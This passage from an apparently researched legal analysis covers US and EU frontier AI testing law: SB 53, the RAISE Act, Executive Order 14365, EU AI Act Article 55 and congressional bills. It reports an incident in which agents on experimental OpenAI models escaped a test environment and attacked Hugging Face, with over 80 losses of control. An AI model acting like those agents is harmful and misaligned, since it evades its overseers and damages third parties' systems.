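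The export-control dispute fits *Vullo* less well. Officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw a model within 90 minutes and used a legal power when it did not, which satisfies several factors. But *Vullo* protects speech, and a government that demands a product's withdrawal because it believes the product is dangerous is not necessarily suppressing anyone's views. Anthropic would have had to prove that officials wanted to punish it for its opinions, or that providing the model was itself protected speech. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that encryption source code is speech, but it allowed for regulation of what the code does.

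The evidence about the government's motive conflicts. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes and said the administration valued Anthropic's technology. The quick settlement also suggests that officials mainly wanted changes to the safeguards, though it is consistent with a short punishment too.

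An official may remind companies of a power that the law gives BIS. But if BIS has no power over remote access, Kessler's remark about its "tools" was a threat to do something unlawful, and a company that gives in never gets to prove it was unlawful. Even a company that sued and won might receive little. In 2025 the Second Circuit ruled that Vullo could not be held liable for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer under similar pressure would do better to seek an injunction, and would need to sue before the government withdrew the threat.

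## California and New York testing laws and the federal order against them

California and New York have put AI testing duties into statute. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it and disclose the results. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to weaken state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so it relies on lawsuits, grant conditions and federal agencies.

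### Which developers the laws cover

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the final RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), have nearly identical definitions. Both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. President Biden's order used the same threshold. Trump's revocation of that order removed the threshold from federal reporting policy, and it returned in state law eight months later.

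A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. xAI would qualify as large through the revenue of its parent company, SpaceX, even if its own revenue were below the threshold.

Most testing-related duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but both statutes impose civil penalties only on large developers.

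A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. These categories are broader than the cyber capabilities that the National Security Agency measures under Trump's June 2026 order.

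### A duty to follow one's own testing plan

California and New York both require large developers to publish and follow a method for assessing catastrophic risks and to disclose what the assessments found, but neither state requires any particular test.

SB 53 requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework", in effect its own safety plan. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, reviews its assessments before releasing a model, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from models it uses internally.

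SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and then holds them to that choice. If a company's plan promises to test before release whether each new model can help with biological weapons, skipping that test violates the law, even though no provision mentions it. A company whose plan promises only a written review by experts is required to do only the review.

A developer probably could not avoid assessment altogether. Both statutes define the plan as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no method of assessment would not qualify. But an assessment does not have to include experiments on the model, and neither law sets a minimum amount of testing or a passing score. A company that publishes alarming results can still release the model, unless its own plan prohibits it.

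California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York officials therefore have somewhat better grounds for rejecting a vague plan.

A developer can also change its plan, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could drop an inconvenient test, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later. The explanation would be public, so customers and journalists could ask why the developer dropped the test.

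Lawmakers in both states considered stricter rules than they enacted. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes a July 2025 version of SB 53 that required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own plans. The enacted law does not require these audits. A later analysis from the California Legislature lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In New York, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a replacement text, and signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

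### What developers must disclose

A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that had used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Developers can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

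Sharing a model mainly so that someone can evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can give the federal government early access under Trump's voluntary program without publishing a report first. Sharing the model with that program's "trusted partners" probably counts, because they receive it for use. The state reports could therefore come due before the public gets the model.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The states also require confidential reports on models that developers use internally, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to learn about.

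| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it |
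| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Office that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek that penalty | The state attorney general only | The state attorney general |

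New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement that lists their owners and contact people. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office does not have to approve the model, so registration is not a license. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for these companies. Registered developers must also share the cost of running the office.

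New York's office can write regulations that add reporting or publication requirements, such as more detail about test results, without waiting for the legislature. The statute does not clearly let the office order new tests, because the additional requirements it describes concern information.

### Enforcement in California

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied the allegation. The group could not sue because only the attorney general can seek penalties. Still, an outsider could compare OpenAI's published plan with its conduct, which was not possible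 with the confidential reports under Biden's order.

A much larger case followed a test that went wrong in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI software. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco.

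The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, used a test environment with known weaknesses and failed to monitor it properly. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that Attorney General Bonta had singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

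The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 leaves such laws in place, since its duties add to those under other laws. The older laws also have practical advantages. A court can order a company to end a public nuisance, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements to customers and allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up quickly for a company with millions of users.

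Some of Bonta's allegations would also fall under SB 53. He says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which would violate the statute if those policies were part of the company's published plan. He also says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack may not have triggered the duty to report critical incidents. An incident counts as critical only if it involves death or bodily injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack on another company's computers that injures nobody might meet none of these criteria. New York's RAISE Act has the same definition, so such an attack might not have to be reported there either, despite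 the state's shorter deadline. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Why an order cannot preempt a state law

Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* on December 11, 2025, about ten weeks after California enacted SB 53. He complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and called for a single, minimally burdensome national standard.

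Preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The clause makes the Constitution, treaties and "the Laws of the United States" superior to state law. A president's policy is not one of those laws, and Congress has passed no statute on testing frontier models that an order could rely on.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States violated the rights of Mexican prisoners by not telling them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow the ruling. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas because the president could not make the ruling binding domestic law by himself. Bush lost even though he was acting in foreign affairs, where presidents have more power than they do over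 product safety.

In his order, Trump tells officials to look for legal grounds to challenge state laws and asks two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. He does not claim to preempt any state law directly. The advisers may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. Frontier testing laws are not on this list of protected subjects, though the advisers can add to it.

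The order names only one state law, a Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination. But Trump also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Officials who wanted to target SB 53 or the RAISE Act would probably use that category.

### Lawsuits by the Justice Department

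Trump's order gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on January 9, 2026, in the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). The order suggests two grounds for a challenge, that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations, and allows others.

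The main objection is that a task force can only make arguments in court. A state law that conflicts with the president's policy is still valid unless it also conflicts with a statute, a regulation or the Constitution. The theory that federal regulations preempt the state laws is weak, because developers have no federal testing duty that those laws could contradict. A company can take part in Trump's voluntary program and still file state reports.

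The Justice Department's first prominent case concerned Colorado. On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block the Colorado AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Two weeks later, the department moved to join the suit.

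The department relied only on equal protection. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join important equal protection cases about race, sex or religion, so this argument also made it easy for the department to join the lawsuit.

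That argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law treats people differently by race or sex or requires developers to change a model's answers about them. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 by late 2026. If it did, it would have to rely mainly on an interstate commerce claim, since the federal government has no free speech rights to assert against a state. A developer would be better placed to bring a First Amendment claim.

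### Conditions on federal money

Trump also tried to discourage state AI laws by restricting federal funding. He told the Commerce Department to issue a notice by March 11, 2026, on a roughly $42 billion state broadband program. As far as federal law allowed, the notice had to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the money not spent on building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could keep its eligibility by agreeing not to enforce the law while it received the money.

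The legal theory is that the federal government may set conditions on its grants, and states can decline the money. Congress often sets such conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the grant and not so heavy that states have no real choice.

The main objection is that Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and an agency can add only those that a statute allows. The Ninth Circuit rejected Trump's order on sanctuary cities for this reason. The broadband statute is about internet access, which has little to do with a duty to publish AI safety plans. The drafters evidently saw this problem, because Trump told Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. Courts are also wary of new conditions on a program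 that states have already joined.

The order itself would be harder to challenge than the one on sanctuary cities. It limits the broadband condition to what federal law allows, and directs other agencies only to determine what they may do. A state would have a stronger case once an agency had refused it money. Even if the agency won, SB 53 would remain in force until California's legislature changed it or the state agreed not to enforce it, and California might well give up the grant instead.

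### A federal disclosure standard

A valid federal regulation can displace state law, so Trump also turned to agencies that write regulations. He told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding within 90 days after Commerce published its list of state laws. The FCC would consider adopting a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The proceeding is most relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are largely disclosure laws.

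The FCC would first need authority from Congress. The Communications Act of 1934 gives it power over communication by wire and radio, and the government could argue that the act covers AI models because people reach them over such networks. That reasoning would let the FCC regulate nearly any online business, a power courts have not accepted. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to the FCC's view that the act covers AI models.

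The FCC has lost a similar dispute over state law. In 2017 it repealed most of its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and tried to stop states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state rules in an area it had said it lacked power to regulate. California had passed its own net neutrality law, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit let the state enforce it.

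Even a lawful federal standard might leave much of each state's law in place. If a developer can file a federal report and also publish a state one, the two duties do not strictly conflict, so the FCC would have to show that Congress let it make its standard exclusive. Both states can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if it is at least as strict, though New York would still want a copy of each report.

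If the FCC overcame these objections, its rule would be the most durable result of the order, because a later president could repeal it only through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The rule would also require developers to disclose information to the public or the government, which would be odd for an administration that wants light regulation.

### The trade commission's policy statement

Trump told the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement by March 11, 2026, on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The statement had to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that a company cannot obey both a federal law against deception and a state law that makes its model give false answers.

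A court would first have to agree that the state law requires deception. The FTC's statement would carry little weight on that question, because it would only be guidance. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration when the agency announced, without first inviting comment on the point, that its labeling rules preempted state lawsuits.

The theory also has almost nothing to do with testing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not dictate a model's answers, and both forbid developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk. A developer can easily comply with both laws and the FTC Act.

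A later president can revoke the order and disband the task force, but a court judgment against a state law would remain in effect.

### The First Amendment

A developer could challenge the state laws as compelled speech. That challenge would be stronger than one against Biden's reporting requirement, because the state laws require companies to publish their plans and risk assessments.

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient when a state makes a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. They are much stricter when the state makes a business express an opinion. A developer would argue that how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is a matter of opinion on which experts disagree.

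The best precedent for such a developer is the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to write reports on how their products might harm children and to give those reports to the attorney general on request. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and pushed them to remove it. Together with *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the ruling suggests the Ninth Circuit will examine California's reporting laws closely.

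California could answer that those cases were about speech that users post and read, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A summary of how a model performed in a hacking test is also largely factual, and the law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and explain its approach in its own words. The incident reports seem safest from legal challenge because they describe past events. The published judgments about catastrophic risk are the most vulnerable.

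xAI's December 2025 lawsuit over a different California law, AB 2013, may clarify the issue. AB 2013 makes developers disclose information about their training data, and xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A judge refused to block the law while the case proceeded, and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in the spring of 2026. A victory for xAI would help a challenger to SB 53, though SB 53 is easier to defend on trade secrets because it allows redactions. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

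A loss in court might not end either law. Each has a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the valid parts if they strike down others. If a court struck down only the duty to publish a plan, the state could argue that a large developer still had to write one and follow it. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade excessively, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Trump's order invokes it, claiming that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

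The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. Challengers usually have to show that a law favors local businesses, which SB 53 does not do. It applies equally to every large developer, and many of them have their headquarters in California.

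A court may still strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The burden here looks modest because one plan and one report can satisfy both states, and a company can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within New York's 72 hours. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law built on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The argument about conflicting rules would be stronger if states required different tests, or if New York's office used its power to add many requirements of its own.

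The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, but a court could avoid the problem of its reach outside California by presuming that the legislature meant to regulate only conduct with some connection to the state. That connection would be easy to show for any company that sells its model there.

### Preemption by Congress, and repeal

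Congress is the greatest threat to both laws. It clearly has power over a product that companies sell nationwide, and one sentence in a federal statute could displace state duties on frontier testing. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Preemption bills were before Congress in 2026, but none had become law by mid-November.

The states can also repeal or weaken their own laws. Each legislature would need a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. California's voters could repeal SB 53 through a ballot initiative, an option New Yorkers do not have. Unlike the Defense Production Act, neither law expires if legislators do nothing.

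The state laws seem more likely to be amended than repealed. New York replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act three months after the governor first signed it, before any of its requirements took effect. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers, but changing them will require a new statute. If more efficient training methods make it possible to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 will not cover those models until the legislature acts.

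Both laws also depend heavily on each state's elected attorney general. If the attorney general declines to bring cases, the duties remain, but a developer that ignores its own testing plan faces little risk of a penalty. Neither law lets private citizens bring cases instead. A later attorney general could resume enforcement without new legislation.

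## Testing duties in the EU AI Act and in bills before Congress

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make large developers follow testing plans that they write themselves. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them. That duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and officials gained the power to enforce it a year later. Congress has passed nothing similar, though members of both parties have written bills. The Democrats who will control both chambers from January 2027 plan to propose mandatory independent testing.

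### The models Europe covers

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The testing duty applies only to models with "systemic risk", the nearest European equivalent of frontier models. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

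The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and the two state laws. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can update the criteria as technology changes, unless the European Parliament or the national governments object.

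The duty may not apply to models that a company uses only internally, because the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models. SB 53 at least requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

### What Article 55 makes a developer do

*Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires a developer to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, the developer must conduct and document adversarial testing (also called red-team testing). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and secure the model against theft and hacking.

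The EU AI Act requires companies to do adversarial testing of covered models, a duty that no US measure contains. Biden's order did not require red-team tests, and SB 53 requires them only if a developer's own plan promises them.

European legislators did not list the tests or set a passing score. The phrase "state of the art" lets officials expect better tests as methods improve, but it leaves developers unsure whether their tests are good enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Companies may sign the code voluntarily and use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't sign must convince the AI Office in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the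 chapter on safety and security.

Companies that sign that chapter agree to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must normally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Each company sets the criteria for that judgment, much as it would under SB 53, but has to defend them to a regulator that can test the model.

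### The AI Office's own tests

The AI Office is part of the Commission and supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these do not establish whether the developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The evaluators can ask for access to source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

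After an evaluation, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Lutnick got Fable 5 withdrawn by relying on a doubtful claim that access to a running model is an export. The Commission would not need such a claim, but it would have to show that the measure was necessary. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so the office may discover a problem only after people have started using the model.

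For the first year of the testing duty, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that these powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under Article 55. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into sexually explicit images that people had made with xAI's Grok, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). How strictly the AI Office will judge a developer's tests is therefore still unknown.

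### How the EU softened other parts of the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a package called the digital omnibus. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The package postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Makers of AI built into regulated products such as toys got until August 2028.

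The amendments did not delay enforcement of the testing duty for general-purpose models. But the EU postponed other binding rules only about two years after enacting them, and it could do the same to Article 55. That would take much longer than revoking an executive order. President Trump ended the US reporting duty with one signature on his first day in office, whereas the omnibus needed a Commission proposal and months of negotiation between the Parliament and the national governments. Negotiation also let legislators add restrictions. Since December 2, 2026, the same package has outlawed AI tools that make sexual material about people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to Help Net Security.

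### One developer, three penalties

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The table compares this ceiling with the maximum penalties under SB 53 and section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The last column is based on the assumption that a euro is worth slightly more than a dollar.

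| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the developer needs to earn that much |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €600 million | 11 days |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 25 minutes |
| Section 705 | $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both | About 15 seconds |

The American amounts can be somewhat higher in practice. California can seek a separate penalty for each violation, but it would have to prove at least 600 violations to match the European ceiling. A general federal law on criminal fines may also let a court fine a company up to $200,000 for defying section 705, about what this developer earns in five minutes. Of the penalties compared here, only those under section 705 include prison.

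A first European fine would probably be well below the ceiling. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and the EU's courts can cancel or reduce the fine. Still, European regulators have imposed large fines on American technology companies. In 2023, for example, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion under the EU's privacy law.

### A bill that would make developers submit models

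The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act contains the clearest testing duty of the American bills. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced it in September 2025. It would direct the Department of Energy to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas the European and Californian figures are maximums. At the minimum rate, the developer in the table would take about two years to owe €600 million, and it could not legally sell the model during that time.

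The bill would fill the main gap in Trump's June 2026 order, which lets developers decline testing. Like Article 55, it sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly on the tests. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not appear to have received a committee vote, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

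Some bills would require tests for other dangers. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), which would require evaluations before deployment. It addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so its tests would reveal little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

### The Great American AI Act

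On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a broader proposal, a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

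The draft would set federal requirements for transparency about frontier models, reporting of critical safety incidents and protection of whistleblowers. It also has provisions on independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would check developers' work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists audits among the draft's key provisions. The draft therefore resembles SB 53 with outside checking added. An audit verifies a developer's claims about its tests, whereas under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill the government would test the model.

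In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate development, so the clause would probably suspend most of their testing duties. It would not repeal them, so if Congress let the preemption expire, the states could enforce their laws again without another vote.

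Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal programs into law. In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved an earlier Obernolte bill to establish a center at NIST similar to CAISI, the government's testing office, but the bill never became law. Such a statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing CAISI by announcement and strengthen its claim to funding. It would not require developers to submit models unless Congress added that duty.

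Obernolte and Trahan published the text to collect comments before introducing it, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Congressional Research Service still called it a discussion draft in July. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that, by September, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

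### Amodei's proposal

The most detailed plan from a developer came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June 2026. The *Framework* proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that civil penalties would depend on global annual revenue, as in Europe, and would rise with repeated violations.

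On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what each would involve:

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would complete one whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
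- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
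- **A speed limit.** A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors, to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element goes beyond both Article 55 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because it would let officials stop a model before release and even before training. The first two would also cover internal models, which the EU AI Act may not cover. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model, so that officials do not act arbitrarily or in secret. Anthropic has an interest in such a process because in June it had to disable Fable 5 within hours under a law that exempts export controls from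 most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A statute along the lines Amodei suggests would give the government more power over developers, but would also give developers published procedures and probably a way to appeal.

If Congress granted the blocking power expressly, challengers could not use the arguments that defeated the emergency tariffs. They might argue instead that the "unacceptable risk" standard gives officials too much discretion. The Supreme Court has rarely accepted this kind of argument since 1935, and rejected one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where it required only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle". The outcome of a First Amendment challenge to a ban on releasing a model would be harder to predict.

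Amodei also opposes broad preemption. He argues that a federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses these arguments. His position conflicts with those of the Great American AI Act's sponsors and the White House, which recommended in March 2026 that Congress preempt burdensome state AI laws.

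### Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to suit themselves. His argument is about fixed costs, since an audit or a team of embedded evaluators costs much the same whether a developer has $50 billion in sales or $5 million. Large laboratories can afford this, particularly when they sell a single family of models. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks thinks the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

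The force of this point depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, and a statute could copy SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. A business that adapts an existing model is a harder case because it may get a very capable model for little money. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat such a business as the developer of a new model only if its changes used more than a third of the original training computation, or a substitute figure if the original is unknown. A similar rule would exempt nearly all the custom models that worry Sacks.

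An exemption based on size leaves out smaller models, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about those too, especially ones that people can download and strip of safeguards. Congress could lower the threshold, but that would make Sacks's objection more persuasive.

The companies' role has also drawn criticism from the left. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a better objection to the testing provisions than Sacks's. If officials license outside testers, the largest developers will be the testers' main customers and have most of the relevant expertise, so the testers may be reluctant to fail them. Government testers would have less reason to please developers, but CAISI would need a much larger budget.

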